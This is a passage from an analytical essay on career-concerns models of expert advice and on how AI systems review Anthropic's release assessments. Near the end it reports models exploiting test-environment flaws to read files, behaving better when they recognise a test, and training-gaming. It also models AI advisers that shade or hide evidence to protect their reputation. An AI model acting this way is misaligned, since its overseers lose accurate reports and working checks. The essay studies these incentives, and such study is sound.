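In the row for a reputation of 0.5, the career penalty equals her expected direct gain at the cutoff. On average, 65.1 per cent of her risky recommendations succeed, while her confidence at the cutoff is 55.3 per cent, a shortfall of 0.099. The two possible reputations are 0.266 apart. Multiplying the shortfall by this gap and by 4 gives a career penalty of 0.105. Her expected direct gain is 0.553 − 0.447, which is also about 0.105 before rounding.

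The cutoff rises with reputation up to about 0.7 and then falls almost to the best cutoff. Claim (b) is therefore true only of advisers who are still building a reputation. The distinction between confidence and evidence, which mattered for Holmström's manager, does not change this conclusion, because the evidence that the adviser requires also rises and then falls, peaking at a reputation of about 0.55.

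The exact figures depend on the chosen values, and a γ of 4 is high. At the three middle reputations, it violates a condition that Lukyanov and colleagues use to rule out other equilibria, so the cutoffs in the table are still equilibria but may not be the only ones. In the paper's own numerical example, career concerns are weaker relative to the precision gap and the direct stake. An adviser with a reputation of 0.5 then uses a cutoff of 0.525 when 0.5 would be best, and she holds back about a tenth of the worthwhile projects.

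The fall in caution at the highest reputations is more robust than the figures, because it follows from Bayes' rule and a direct stake that does not shrink as reputation grows. If the value of reputation were nonlinear, the peak would move, perhaps very close to 1. But as long as that value changes smoothly and able advisers sometimes fail, one more outcome barely matters to an adviser everyone already trusts. A model in which caution rises to the very top would need another feature, such as a direct stake that shrinks as reputation grows.

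Lukyanov and Vlasova predict that respected experts recommend risky options less often and succeed more often when they do, and they propose to look for both patterns in data on seniority. The success rate in the table's last column rises with reputation throughout, even where the cutoff falls, because better judgement alone makes recommendations more accurate. A high success rate among senior advisers is therefore not evidence that they are more cautious. How often they recommend the risky option is better evidence. In this example, that frequency falls from 46 per cent at a reputation of 0.1 to 39 per cent at 0.5, then rises to nearly 50 per cent at 0.99.

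### When a reviewer catches mistakes

*Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* also better explains how an approval step affects an adviser. If a reviewer inside the organisation checks every risky recommendation, catches a fixed share of the bad projects and never stops a good one, the effect on the career penalty depends on whether outsiders hear about the vetoes.

If vetoes are public, the penalty does not change. A veto and a failure both prove that the adviser recommended a bad project, so they damage her reputation equally. If vetoes are confidential, outsiders see only that nothing was launched, and they cannot tell whether the project was vetoed or the adviser said "hold".

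For the adviser with a reputation of 0.5 in the table, a confidential reviewer who catches one bad project in five reduces the career penalty at her existing cutoff from 0.105 to 0.016. The penalty falls for two reasons. Some of her mistakes now stay hidden, and saying "hold" now lowers her reputation slightly, from 0.5 to 0.492, because some of the projects that never launched were bad recommendations that the reviewer caught.

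The result depends on a reviewer who catches the mistakes of able and less able advisers equally well, and on an organisation that can keep a secret. Secrecy has drawbacks that the model leaves out, such as outsiders knowing less about whom to trust. Most of the paper is about payments that would correct the caution, and it favours failure protection over a success bonus.

### Longer careers

All of these models cover one decision. In an appendix, Lukyanov and Vlasova add a second period to theirs and report that the prospect of advising again lowers the first-period cutoff for an adviser with a reputation of 0.2 and raises it for one with a reputation of 0.8. This is hard to reconcile with their assumption that she values reputation in proportion to its level. If observers' beliefs fit her behaviour and she knows no more about her ability than they do, she expects her reputation to be the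 same, on average, after the second period as before it. The second period then makes success and failure in the first more important by the same factor, so the cutoff should not move.

*Endogenous Vindication* models a long career more carefully. A client needs the expert's certificate to carry out a project, and then decides how hard to work on it. Success requires both a good project and enough effort. Clients work harder on projects certified by experts they trust, so how strongly a failure suggests a bad project depends on how much the client trusted the expert.

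Suppose a favourable assessment is right 90 per cent of the time if the expert is able and 60 per cent if she is not, and her reputation is 0.5. If the client works so little that a good project succeeds only 30 per cent of the time, a failure lowers her reputation to 0.47, since poor execution is the likely explanation. If the client works hard enough to raise that to 75 per cent, a failure lowers her reputation to 0.37. A success raises it to 0.6 in both cases. Extra effort by clients can therefore hurt the expert. Lukyanov and Vlasova prove that making effort easier for clients can lead her to stop giving advice, even though each project would be worth more.

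This effect does not extend claim (b) to the highest reputations, even though it seems to supply the missing basis for relative diagnosticity by making failure more revealing when the expert is trusted. When observers are almost certain about the expert, they have so little doubt left that she always releases a favourable certificate. Under some further conditions, she gives advice only when her reputation is above a certain level, which is the opposite of being cautious at the highest reputations.

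Her silence at other reputations also has a different cause from the caution in *Paying for Failure*. Her silence requires the value of reputation to be nonlinear, and here her risk aversion about future wages makes it so. If the value were proportional to her reputation, she would release every favourable certificate that a client was willing to act on. Her assessments are only favourable or unfavourable, and a certificate proves which one she has, so observers who see it know as much about the project as she does. No recommendation is therefore secretly weaker than the rest.

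Lukyanov and Vlasova also construct a case, using a suitably curved value of reputation, in which an expert gives advice at low and high reputations but not in between. A success can then raise her reputation into the middle range, where she stops giving advice. Her reputation stays there because observers learn nothing new about her while she is silent. If observers occasionally receive other evidence of her ability, a high-ability expert eventually gives advice again, but the wait can be long.

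Lashkery and Lukyanov describe an adviser who proposes projects with a warning that the standard procedure may not be enough. After an outcome that improves her reputation, she withholds the next project. During the pause, the incoming team misses its chance to learn the standard procedure from the previous team. When she resumes, that team finds it cheaper to use a more intensive method, which nearly always leaves open whether her warning was right. Her reputation is the same when she resumes as when she withheld the project, and only the likelihood of an informative test has changed. Lashkery and Lukyanov establish this for a constructed numerical example and others close to it, so they show that it can happen, not that it generally does. Even so, an observer who recorded only her reputation and recommendations could not explain why she stopped or started again.

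## Other career-concerns models and the record of human advisers

In the models so far, advisers know no more about their own ability than observers do, and observers judge each adviser separately, by her competence. Other economists have changed these assumptions one at a time and found that an adviser may take too many risks instead of too few, or repeat whatever people already believe. The record of human advisers, mostly in finance, is enough to check some of the predictions.

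### Advisers who know their own ability

In Chen's (2015) *Career Concerns and Excessive Risk Taking*, the manager knows how talented she is, and this reverses Holmström's result. The manager always takes too much risk, even if she dislikes gambling with her reputation.

The reason is that choosing the safe option now makes her look a little less talented. In Chen's model, talent helps the risky option succeed, as a surgeon's skill helps an operation, so talented people choose it more often.

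Suppose a project's quality, x, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A talented manager succeeds with probability x and a less talented one with probability 0.8x. Success gains 1 and failure loses 1, so the firm wants the talented manager to go ahead when x is above 0.5, and the other when it is above 0.625. If observers believe that both do this, a manager with a reputation of 0.5 will end up with a reputation of

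- 0.606 if she takes the risk and succeeds;
- 0.488 if she takes the risk and fails;
- 0.444 if she takes the safe option.

The manager does better by failing than by not trying, so she has a reason to take on projects that the firm would not want. Chen proves that failing is still better for her in equilibrium, under a condition on how the two success rates compare. Letting her prove the quality of her project doesn't solve the problem, because she wants to show her own ability.

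A talented adviser on an AI release reads the evidence better, but her talent does not make the AI model safer. Schulte and Felgenhauer (2016) study this kind of advice in *Preselection and Expert Advice*. In their model, a smart adviser always knows whether a project is good, while a mediocre one has evidence that is only usually right. Each knows which kind she is and cares only about seeming smart. Observers see the outcome only if she recommends the project, and a failure then exposes her as mediocre. They call rejection a "safe haven" because observers cannot tell a mediocre adviser who rejects a project from a smart one who rejects a bad project.

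Suppose 70 per cent of projects are good and the mediocre adviser's evidence is right 80 per cent of the time. If her evidence is favourable, the probability that the project is good is 0.56/0.62, or 0.903. This is just above the best cutoff of 0.9 in the release example, so she ought to recommend the project. Solving the model with these numbers, under its assumption that smart advisers tell the truth, shows how often she does.

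| Reputation | Share of favourable evidence on which a mediocre adviser recommends the project |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 100% |
| 0.78 | 100% |
| 0.90 | 80% |
| 0.95 | 44% |
| 0.97 and above | 0% |

This is claim (b), that caution grows with reputation, and here caution does not decline at the highest reputations. The adviser has no direct stake in good projects that would make her less cautious, and she knows that observers overrate her. But few respected advisers are overrated in this way. By definition, only 3 in 100 advisers with a reputation of 0.97 are mediocre, so among all advisers at any one reputation, no more than about 3 per cent of favourable evidence is wasted.

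Chen reaches the opposite result to Schulte and Felgenhauer, although the advisers in both models know their own ability. The result depends on whether ability makes the risky option succeed or only helps people judge it. If ability brings success, able people choose the risky option more often, so holding back suggests low ability. If it only improves judgement, able people hold back whenever a project is bad, so observers associate a "hold" with ability.

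In Schulte and Felgenhauer's model, the organisation may also screen projects and consult the adviser only about the promising ones. She then infers from being consulted that the project is promising, and becomes readier to recommend going ahead. The organisation can end up making worse decisions than if it had never screened.

In a model that Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole published in 1996, managers make a series of decisions and know how good their own evidence is. Able managers have more precise evidence and so respond to it more strongly. A novice who wants to look able therefore makes bigger changes than her evidence warrants. Later in her career, a big change would suggest that her earlier choices were wrong, so she becomes conservative, in the sense that she sticks to those choices. An adviser who did the same after years of recommending releases would recommend another.

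### Saying what observers expect

Many experts have no option like "hold", where a mistake stays hidden. Whatever an economist forecasts about a recession, everybody will learn whether one came. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) study this situation in *Reputational cheap talk*. Cheap talk is the economists' term for statements that a speaker can make freely but cannot prove. In their model, an expert reports on some fact and wants observers, who later learn the truth, to think that her information is accurate.

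Their simplest example has two possible signals, one good and one bad. Suppose an adviser has a reputation of 0.5 and, as before, her signal about an AI model is right 80 per cent of the time if she is able and 60 per cent if she is less able. She then expects it to be right 70 per cent of the time. If observers believe that she reports it honestly, her reputation again becomes 0.571 when she proves right and 0.333 when she proves wrong. She therefore wants to report whatever is more likely to be true, which depends on what everybody believed before she saw the signal.

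Suppose everybody starts by giving the model a 60 per cent chance of being safe. Bad evidence lowers this to 0.18/0.46, or 39 per cent, so the adviser reports the bad news. If everybody starts at 80 per cent, bad evidence lowers the chance only to 0.24/0.38, or 63 per cent. Reporting "unsafe" would then give her an expected reputation of 0.421, compared with 0.484 for reporting "safe", so she hides the bad news. Observers can work out that she would say "safe" whatever she saw, so they learn nothing from her report.

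The adviser is honest only if the starting probability lies between 1 − A and A, where A is the accuracy she expects of her own evidence. Here that range is 30 to 70 per cent. Outside it, she agrees with the prevailing view, so in a company that expected its model to fail, she would hide good news.

An adviser who is too optimistic can lead a company to release too little. If the best cutoff for release is a 0.9 probability of safety, an honest good report would justify a release by raising the probability from 0.8 to 0.903. But because the adviser says "safe" whatever she finds, the probability stays at 0.8 and the company holds the model back.

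The example also counts against claim (b). Both observers and a respected adviser herself expect her evidence to be more accurate, so she is honest over a wider range, even when that means contradicting people. The range is 38 to 62 per cent at a reputation of 0.1 and 22 to 78 per cent at 0.9.

With only two signals, an adviser can still be completely honest if opinion is divided. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that complete honesty is almost never possible when her evidence can take any value along a scale. An extreme report looks like noise, so she shades it towards what observers expect. Once observers allow for the shading, she can communicate only coarse categories. In one of their examples, she can say only whether her evidence lies above or below the expected value. Their earlier paper, *Professional Advice* (1999), describes this as conveying the direction of the evidence but not its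 intensity.

Not knowing how sure the adviser is becomes a serious problem when the best cutoff is high. A company that should release only if the system is more than 90 per cent likely to be safe needs to distinguish an adviser who is 95 per cent sure from one who is 75 per cent sure, but both may say "probably safe". Rational observers know how much they can infer from such a phrase, so their beliefs are right on average but less precise than the adviser's own. If the adviser values reputation in proportion to its level, she doesn't gain on average from the vagueness.

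In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani tested the theory in a laboratory. Some participants reported on an uncertain state, and others saw the true state and then judged how well informed the reporters were. As the theory predicts, reporters were more truthful when the state was more uncertain, and when evaluators assumed that reporters always told the truth. Standard theory does not explain some of the other behaviour they observed.

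Catonini and Stepanov (2019), in *Reputation and Information Aggregation*, use the Finnish phone maker Nokia as an example from outside the laboratory. According to a case study they cite, middle managers saw signs that the company needed a radical change of strategy after the iPhone appeared. Top managers routinely asked them for information but displayed confidence in the existing strategy, and the middle managers kept their warnings to themselves. Catonini and Stepanov don't claim to fully explain Nokia's fall, but their model suggests that asking everyone all the time was part of the problem. If leaders ask only when their own evidence contradicts the common view, advisers can infer from being asked that the matter is open, and they then report honestly.

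### Safety in the common choice

Reputational cheap talk can also make advisers copy one another. Suppose again that the model has a 60 per cent chance of being safe, and that two advisers, each with a reputation of 0.5, speak in turn. The first is honest, because 60 per cent is within the range in which she reports honestly. If she says "safe", the chance rises to 78 per cent. That is outside the range for the second adviser, who will now say "safe" whatever her own evidence shows, so her opinion gives the company no further information.

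The best-known model of this behaviour, published by David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein in 1990, includes another reason for copying. Able advisers see the truth, or at least the same misleading clues, so their evidence tends to agree, while the evidence of less able advisers is noise. Agreement therefore looks like a sign of ability. An adviser who is wrong alone looks worse than one who is wrong along with another, because a shared error may mean that the case would have fooled anyone. Scharfstein and Stein attribute the copying mainly to this similarity in able advisers' evidence. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that honesty breaks down even without it, as in the example above, where the two advisers' errors are unrelated.

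In Zwiebel (1995), *Corporate Conservatism and Relative Compensation*, observers judge managers against their peers, which can make the common choice safe even when every manager's results are visible. Managers who follow the industry standard all face much the same luck, so observers can subtract it and judge them accurately. Observers can't judge a manager who tries something new as accurately, so most managers in the model turn down the new method even if it is plainly better.

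Zwiebel's exceptions are the very able and the very weak, who innovate more than managers of average ability. They do so because a manager's pay drops suddenly when her performance looks poor, as when she loses her job. Being judged inaccurately could therefore hurt an average manager, but it is unlikely to hurt a very able one and may help a very weak one. Caution is greatest in the middle, as in *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice*, though for a different reason.

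In these models, an adviser protects her reputation by following her colleagues and competitors, so that she is not alone if the advice turns out to be wrong. Following them looks like caution when most companies in an industry hold doubtful products back, but it leads her to recommend release when most release quickly.

### Seeming biased, and the effect of time

Advisers may also worry about seeming biased. In a 2001 model by Stephen Morris, the adviser wants people to believe that she shares their aims, so that they will listen to her next time.

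Suppose observers think an adviser is equally likely to be impartial or secretly biased towards release. A biased adviser recommends release whatever the evidence, while an impartial one honestly reports evidence that is right 80 per cent of the time. If she says "hold", observers conclude that she is impartial. If she says "release" and the model proves safe, the probability that she is impartial falls from 0.5 to 0.444, because a biased adviser was certain to say it. If the model proves unsafe, the probability falls to 0.167.

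An impartial adviser thus loses trust by recommending a release, even when she turns out to be right. If she values that trust enough, she will say "hold" against her own evidence. This resembles claim (a), that career concerns make advice too cautious, but observers never doubted her competence. The direction of the distortion depends on which bias they suspect, so an adviser with a reputation for excessive worry would have the same reason to recommend a release. As Catonini and Stepanov note, a biased adviser may also report more honestly in order to keep her influence.

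In a 2017 model by Nicolas Klein and Tymofiy Mylovanov, concern for reputation can lead an adviser to report truthfully if she and the organisation deal with each other over a long period. Reputation may therefore distort a long-serving adviser's reports less than one-off models predict.

Englmaier, Filipi and Singh (2010), in *Incentives, Reputation and the Allocation of Authority*, describe another way time can help, in which the employer uses a long relationship to make success more valuable. Their manager, like Holmström's, is less cautious if pay rises faster than reputation. An employer who can make binding long-term promises removes the caution by offering successful managers more future pay and authority than would otherwise be worthwhile.

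### Umpires, analysts and the mistakes they avoid

Tennis provides unusually clean evidence of how people change their decisions when others can expose their mistakes, because cameras record where each ball landed. From 2006, players at top tournaments could challenge a line call, and the Hawk-Eye system would confirm or overrule it on a big screen. In *Human Responses to AI Oversight*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) compared umpires' calls in 109 men's matches without this review and 589 with it.

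Hawk-Eye review made a wrong "out" call more troublesome than a wrong "in" call. An "out" call stops play, so even after the review overrules it, the umpire must decide whether to replay the point or award it, and the decision often infuriates someone. Correcting a wrong "in" call doesn't cause this argument, because the challenger wins the point.

Umpires began to call more balls in. Among balls that landed within 20 mm of the line, the share they called in rose from 42.8 to 49 per cent. The rate of wrong calls rose by 8.5 percentage points, or about a third, for balls out by less than 20 mm, and fell by 4 to 8 points for balls in by up to 40 mm. Almog and colleagues estimate that umpires came to care 37 per cent more about wrongly calling a ball out. The shift took more than a year to develop fully.

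Umpires in effect raised their cutoff for the call that could embarrass them, which is the mechanism behind claim (a). But they may not have raised it too far. Before review began, about 52 per cent of those very close balls landed in but umpires called only 42.8 per cent in, so the change brought their calls closer to the truth. Their careers were not directly at stake, because the tour did not use Hawk-Eye to assess them in those years and television viewers could already see the replays. Public embarrassment is the likelier motive, and it seems to have been enough to change their calls.

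Career concerns can also make advisers too optimistic if employers reward optimism. In *Analyzing the Analysts*, Hong and Kubik (2003) examined how security analysts' forecasts of company earnings related to their later jobs. Accurate analysts were more likely to move up to a prestigious brokerage house. Among equally accurate analysts, those who were more optimistic than the consensus had better career outcomes. Optimism mattered more, and accuracy less, when analysts covered shares that their own employer was helping to sell.

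Such an analyst is in a similar position to a reviewer whose employer hopes to sell the AI model under review. Both want to please the people who decide their futures, and those people profit from good news. In the economic models, the cautious adviser works for someone who wants to know her true ability, which employers do not always want to know.

### Are respected advisers more cautious?

The best-documented human evidence on this question concerns age. Chevalier and Ellison (1999), in *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, followed 453 managers of US share funds in the early 1990s. In an average year 15.5 per cent lost their position, meaning they left and then either disappeared from the data or managed less money elsewhere. Only 2.8 per cent moved to a bigger job, so for most managers the risk of losing their position outweighed the chance of promotion.

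Poor returns put young managers at the greatest risk of losing their positions. A return ten percentage points below average raised that risk by about 7 percentage points for a 44-year-old manager and about 14 for a 34-year-old. Young managers' risk also rose steeply as they fell further behind the market but barely declined as they moved further ahead of it, which gives them a reason to avoid gambling on beating the market.

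Chevalier and Ellison then estimated how much unusual choices raised a manager's chance of losing the position, apart from the effect of returns. They give the increase in percentage points for a portfolio one standard deviation further from the average of similar funds. Unsystematic risk is the part of the variation in a fund's returns that does not follow the market.

| Manager's age and result | Unusual choice of industries | Unusual level of unsystematic risk |
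|---|---|---|
| 35, behind the market | +4.5 | +5.5 |
| 35, ahead of the market | +2.0 | +1.0 |
| 45, behind the market | +2.7 | +2.0 |
| 45, ahead of the market | +0.4 | −2.2 |

Only the three largest figures are statistically distinguishable from zero. They suggest that an unusual choice that fails harms a manager more than an ordinary failure does, and that it harms young managers the most.

The managers' behaviour fits these incentives. A manager ten years older than average took about 7 per cent more unsystematic risk, and her choice of industries deviated about 11 per cent more from that of similar funds.

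Two other professions show the same pattern. In *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000) found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. At equal accuracy, they were also more likely to lose their jobs over bold forecasts, those far from the consensus. Inexperienced analysts stayed closer to the consensus, and younger analysts tended to publish after older ones. Owen Lamont found that the forecasts of macroeconomic forecasters between 1971 and 1989 moved further from the consensus as the forecasters aged.

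So in three professions younger people are more cautious, contrary to Prendergast and Stole's prediction that novices exaggerate. Chevalier and Ellison suggest that young fund managers don't yet know how good they are and learn this at the same time as their employers, whereas the novices in Prendergast and Stole's model know their own ability from the start.

These findings also count against claim (b), but less directly than they seem to, because age is a poor measure of reputation. An older manager has a longer record, so one more result changes opinion of her less, whether that opinion is high or low. She has also kept her job through years when other managers lost theirs. Comparing managers by age therefore can't show whether a young manager with a strong reputation is more cautious than a young unknown one.

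The fund data also don't establish claim (a), because nobody knows how much risk these managers should take. Investors can remove most unsystematic risk by spreading their money, and they earn no reliable reward for bearing it, so some might well prefer the younger managers' more cautious portfolios. The data do support the assumption behind both claims, that people adjust the risks they take to protect their careers.

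Studies that use past performance instead of age come closer to testing claim (b). *Fund Flows, Performance, Managerial Career Concerns, and Risk Taking* reports a roughly U-shaped relation between mutual fund managers' past performance and their risk-taking. Managers far ahead of or far behind their peers were the most likely to increase their risk relative to other funds, and those in between were more careful. Other things being equal, managers took less relative risk when they were in more danger of losing their jobs. Caution that peaks in the middle fits both Zwiebel's model and the hump-shaped cutoff in *Paying for Failure*. But the managers far behind may have been gambling to catch up, a motive that neither reputation model requires.

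*Herding among Investment Newsletters* (Graham, 1999) reports the human result closest to claim (b). It found that analysts were more likely to follow the recommendation of Value Line, a prominent investment newsletter, if their reputation was high, and also if their ability was low. The reputation finding fits claim (b)'s prediction that advisers with high standing play safe.

Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, seem to contradict this. They classified analysts' earnings forecasts as bold or herding, and found that analysts with more experience or more accurate earlier forecasts were more likely to be bold. An accurate record should bring a good reputation, so respected analysts appear to be bolder.

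Both results can be true, because an accurate record signals ability and also builds reputation. In Graham's data, herding increases with reputation and decreases with ability. If ability has the stronger effect, analysts with good records will be bolder overall, even though reputation by itself makes them more careful.

However, neither study covers a choice like "release" or "hold", where a "hold" protects the adviser by hiding whether she was wrong. Readers can check a newsletter's recommendation or an earnings forecast against what happened, whether or not it followed the herd. Following the herd protects an analyst who is wrong because others made the same mistake.

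## Release decisions: what AI systems report on, and which mistakes become visible

The case for reputational caution about AI releases rests on the assumption that a "hold" hides the adviser's mistakes. Whether it does depends on what the adviser reports on and what people learn afterwards. People still make release decisions, but AI systems already prepare much of the evidence, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a Claude model's opinion of its safety assessments.

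### What AI systems contribute

In release decisions, AI systems mostly do sorting and scoring. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report for Claude Opus 4.8, describes how the company sampled several hundred thousand records of the model's behaviour during training before releasing it in May 2026. Software built on the older Opus 4.7 summarised the records and rated each summary for surprising or worrying behaviour, and researchers then read some of the results. An AI system that rates a record as harmless can keep a problem from reaching the people who decide, even though it never recommends release.

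The closest thing to advice is a short section of the system card called "Claude's review of this assessment". Anthropic gives a Claude model a near-final draft of the alignment chapter, which covers whether the new model behaves as its developer intends. It also gives the reviewer access to many of the internal Slack channels where staff discussed the findings. Anthropic then asks the reviewer for a short, publishable opinion on whether the draft misrepresents anything important or leaves out serious concerns.

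The reviewer therefore compares a draft with the discussion behind it. It doesn't estimate how likely a release is to go well, so a draft could pass even if everyone at the company were wrong about the model.

The review of Opus 4.7 in April 2026 was the most critical. Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had withheld from general release nine days earlier, wrote it. According to *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7*, a commentary on the card, Mythos called the chapter a fair summary but found some of the opening bullet points milder than the details below them. Mythos also wrote that staff had assembled the assessment "under real time pressure" and had wanted more time to explain signs that the model behaved better when it recognised a test. There was less evidence from use inside the company than for some earlier models. AllThings.How reports that Anthropic broadly agreed with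 the review. Anthropic released the model and published the review.

Mythos Preview also reviewed the card for Opus 4.8 and found "no false statements and no evidence of bad-faith omission". Its main criticism concerned training-gaming, or behaving in whatever way will score well in training. The draft concluded that the model's speculation about how it would be graded had not affected its outward behaviour, but no test had looked specifically for training-gaming. Anthropic agreed that better measurements would have been desirable.

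By September a newer model, Mythos 5, had taken over as reviewer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes Mythos 5's opinion that the draft was "accurate and unusually candid" but had three omissions. The draft described one incident in which the model had read files outside its test environment, but left out two related observations. It also left out a borderline audit result, and its list of blind spots was incomplete. Anthropic replied that it needed other organisations' permission to describe the two observations, that the audit result was within the noise, and that no feasible number of tests could characterise very rare behaviours.

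Anthropic used the same method on its wider risk report in August. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Mythos 5 could search Slack, internal documents and the company's code, and that it finished its review in 24 minutes. The model began by disclosing its conflict of interest as a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's work.

None of the replies to the three system card reviews announces a change to a release. The reviews seem to serve mainly as a check on disclosure. *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026), by the same commentator as the piece on Opus 4.7, describes the second review's milder tone as a sign that the process has become routine. That may be right, but the tone may also be milder because the second draft had fewer faults.

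Human reviewers have reached harsher conclusions. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's February argument that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, and concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim. But METR was asking a different question, whether the argument justified the conclusion, and a report can fail that test even if it faithfully describes what the company believes.

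Outside reviewers are also not wholly separate from the company. For its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) drafted a summary that Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) describes an earlier arrangement in which METR and an internal stress-testing team read the draft, and Anthropic edited it in response to both.

### Who makes the decision

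At Anthropic, specialists write up their findings and colleagues comment on them. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer then determines how the new model affects its risk assessment. The company has to judge for itself whether the evidence crosses one of its thresholds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, calls these judgements "a function of vibes", though he thinks most of the decisions are good.

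The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* divides the roles more formally. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. Neither OpenAI nor Google appears to publish a review written by one of its own models, as Anthropic does. Automation does affect OpenAI's pace, however. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported in 2025 that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews, and that its head of preparedness credited automation with helping it strike a good balance.

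OpenAI has since changed its rules. In August 2026 it described the original framework as obsolete for systems that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, it introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough for its next step. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release.

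Each of these reviews involves a choice between "release" and "hold", and an AI adviser could contribute to any of them. Staged reviews also make a mistaken "hold" easier to detect. If staff are already using a model when the company decides not to release it, they keep learning how it behaves, though they learn much less about what people outside the company would do with it.

### Which option is risky for the adviser

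Claude reviewers risk a visible mistake when they criticize. Anthropic's staff can check a criticism at once, and the company may rebut it in the same document. If a reviewer misses a problem, it comes to light only when an outsider or a later incident reveals it. A reviewer that wanted to seem competent would therefore report too few problems. Nobody can confirm this from the published reviews, because the number of problems in each draft is unknown.

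The risks to an adviser who had to say "release" or "hold" would depend on what observers later learn. The model described earlier, with a direct stake and consistent beliefs, can be used to calculate them. Suppose half of all new AI models are good and the best cutoff is 0.9. The adviser's reputation is 0.5, and the precision of her judgement is 1 if she is able and 0.8 if she is less able. Observers know that she says "release" only when her confidence is at least 0.9. The table gives her prospects when her confidence is exactly 0.9.

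| What observers learn | Reputation after a release, no known harm | After a release, known harm | Expected after "release" | Expected after "hold" | Career penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome of every release, nothing about holds | 0.526 | 0.185 | 0.491 | 0.500 | 0.009 |
| The outcome of every release, and whether each hold was right | 0.526 | 0.185 | 0.491 | 0.498 | 0.006 |
| One harmful release in five, nothing about holds | 0.505 | 0.185 | 0.498 | 0.500 | 0.002 |

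**Only releases produce observable outcomes.** Most of the cutoff models assume this, and in them the career penalty makes the adviser too cautious. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview comes close to this case. The company's risk framework did not require the decision, according to the commentary on Opus 4.8. Someone who had advised withholding the model could not easily be proved wrong, because there was no general release whose results people could inspect.

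The penalty in the table is small because harm is unlikely at a confidence of 0.9. How far it raises her cutoff depends on how much she values reputation compared with a good decision.

**A rival shows that the hold was wrong.** Suppose another company soon releases a similar system, and it causes no harm. In the table, this removes only about a quarter of the career penalty, which is not enough to cancel the adviser's caution. Observers who know that she demands 0.9 already expect her to hold back many good models, so learning that she held one back lowers her reputation only from 0.5 to 0.497.

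The effect is much stronger if observers treat "hold" as a prediction of harm. An adviser who is 85 per cent confident that a release is safe is right to say "hold", but 85 per cent of similar releases would prove harmless and make her look wrong. This gives her a reason to give the answer everyone expects, as in reputational cheap talk.

For the adviser in the earlier cheap-talk example, whose evidence is right 70 per cent of the time on average, the pull can now cause a bad release. Suppose everybody initially gives a model a 95 per cent chance of being safe. Bad evidence lowers the chance to 89 per cent, just below the best cutoff, so she should say "hold". But her expected reputation is 0.545 if she says "release" and only 0.359 if she says "hold", so she says "release" and the company releases the model without learning about the bad evidence.

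With a cutoff this high, the pull causes most of its harm in companies that expect their models to be safe. If everybody initially put the chance that a model was safe at 20 per cent, she would hide good evidence, but that evidence would raise the chance only to 37 per cent and could not justify a release on its own.

A rival's experience is also an imperfect test, because its system may have different safeguards and may have caused harm that nobody has found yet.

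Harm from a release can take a long time to surface, while a delay is visible immediately. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) describes a gap in Anthropic's classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous requests, which the company failed to notice for eleven months. Anthropic then revised one of its risk ratings retrospectively. The Next Web puts the number of contractor chats without bioweapon filters at 133 million.

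In another example, an outside partner tested Fable 5.1 before its release. In one of thousands of trials, the model exploited a flaw in the test environment to read files it should not have reached. The partner then searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same without the partner noticing. Anthropic rates the incident as mild.

If observers trace only one harmful release in five back to the advice, the career penalty falls by about four fifths, from 0.009 to 0.002. It does not become negative, because hidden harm removes the adviser's reason for caution without giving her a reason to favor release. She would be too ready to recommend release only if saying "hold" had a downside for her.

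Delay can easily damage an adviser's reputation, because customers, colleagues and investors notice when a product is late and may blame the person who held it up. In the example, if a "hold" lowered the adviser's reputation by even half a percentage point, recommending release would become better for her standing, and she would do so below the best cutoff. The time pressure around Opus 4.7 suggests that staff do feel the downside of delay. According to the commentary on Opus 4.8, a laboratory that halted every generation would drop out of the competition.

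Real releases combine these situations. Users may discover within hours that a model gives dangerous answers, while sabotage in a company's code could stay hidden for years. An adviser who cared about reputation could therefore be too cautious about harms that are easy to notice and not cautious enough about hidden ones, even when the hidden ones were worse.

### Trust after an error

These predictions also depend on how harshly people judge an AI system's mistakes. In the classic experiments, which Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published in 2015 as *Algorithm Aversion*, participants chose whether to tie their pay to a statistical model's forecasts or to a person's. Those who had seen the model perform, and therefore make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the person. People lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a human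 who made the same mistake.

One possible reason is that people expect a good machine to be nearly perfect. In the earlier examples, observers expected an able human's risky recommendations to succeed 80 per cent of the time, and a failure lowered her reputation from 0.5 to 0.333. Suppose they expect a success rate of 98 per cent from an able AI adviser and, as with humans, 60 per cent from a less able one. A failure then lowers the AI system's reputation from 0.5 to 0.048, while a success raises it only to 0.620. If reputation were all that mattered to the adviser, and observers kept these beliefs, the AI system's cutoff would be 0.79, compared with 0.70 for the human. High expectations would therefore give an AI adviser more reason for caution, if it cared about its reputation.

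The experiments used simple forecasting models and ordinary participants. A company that uses a language model to review safety evidence knows far more about the model than those participants knew about theirs, and can rerun the same case or inspect the model's reasoning. The company may also have invested too much in the system to abandon it after one error.

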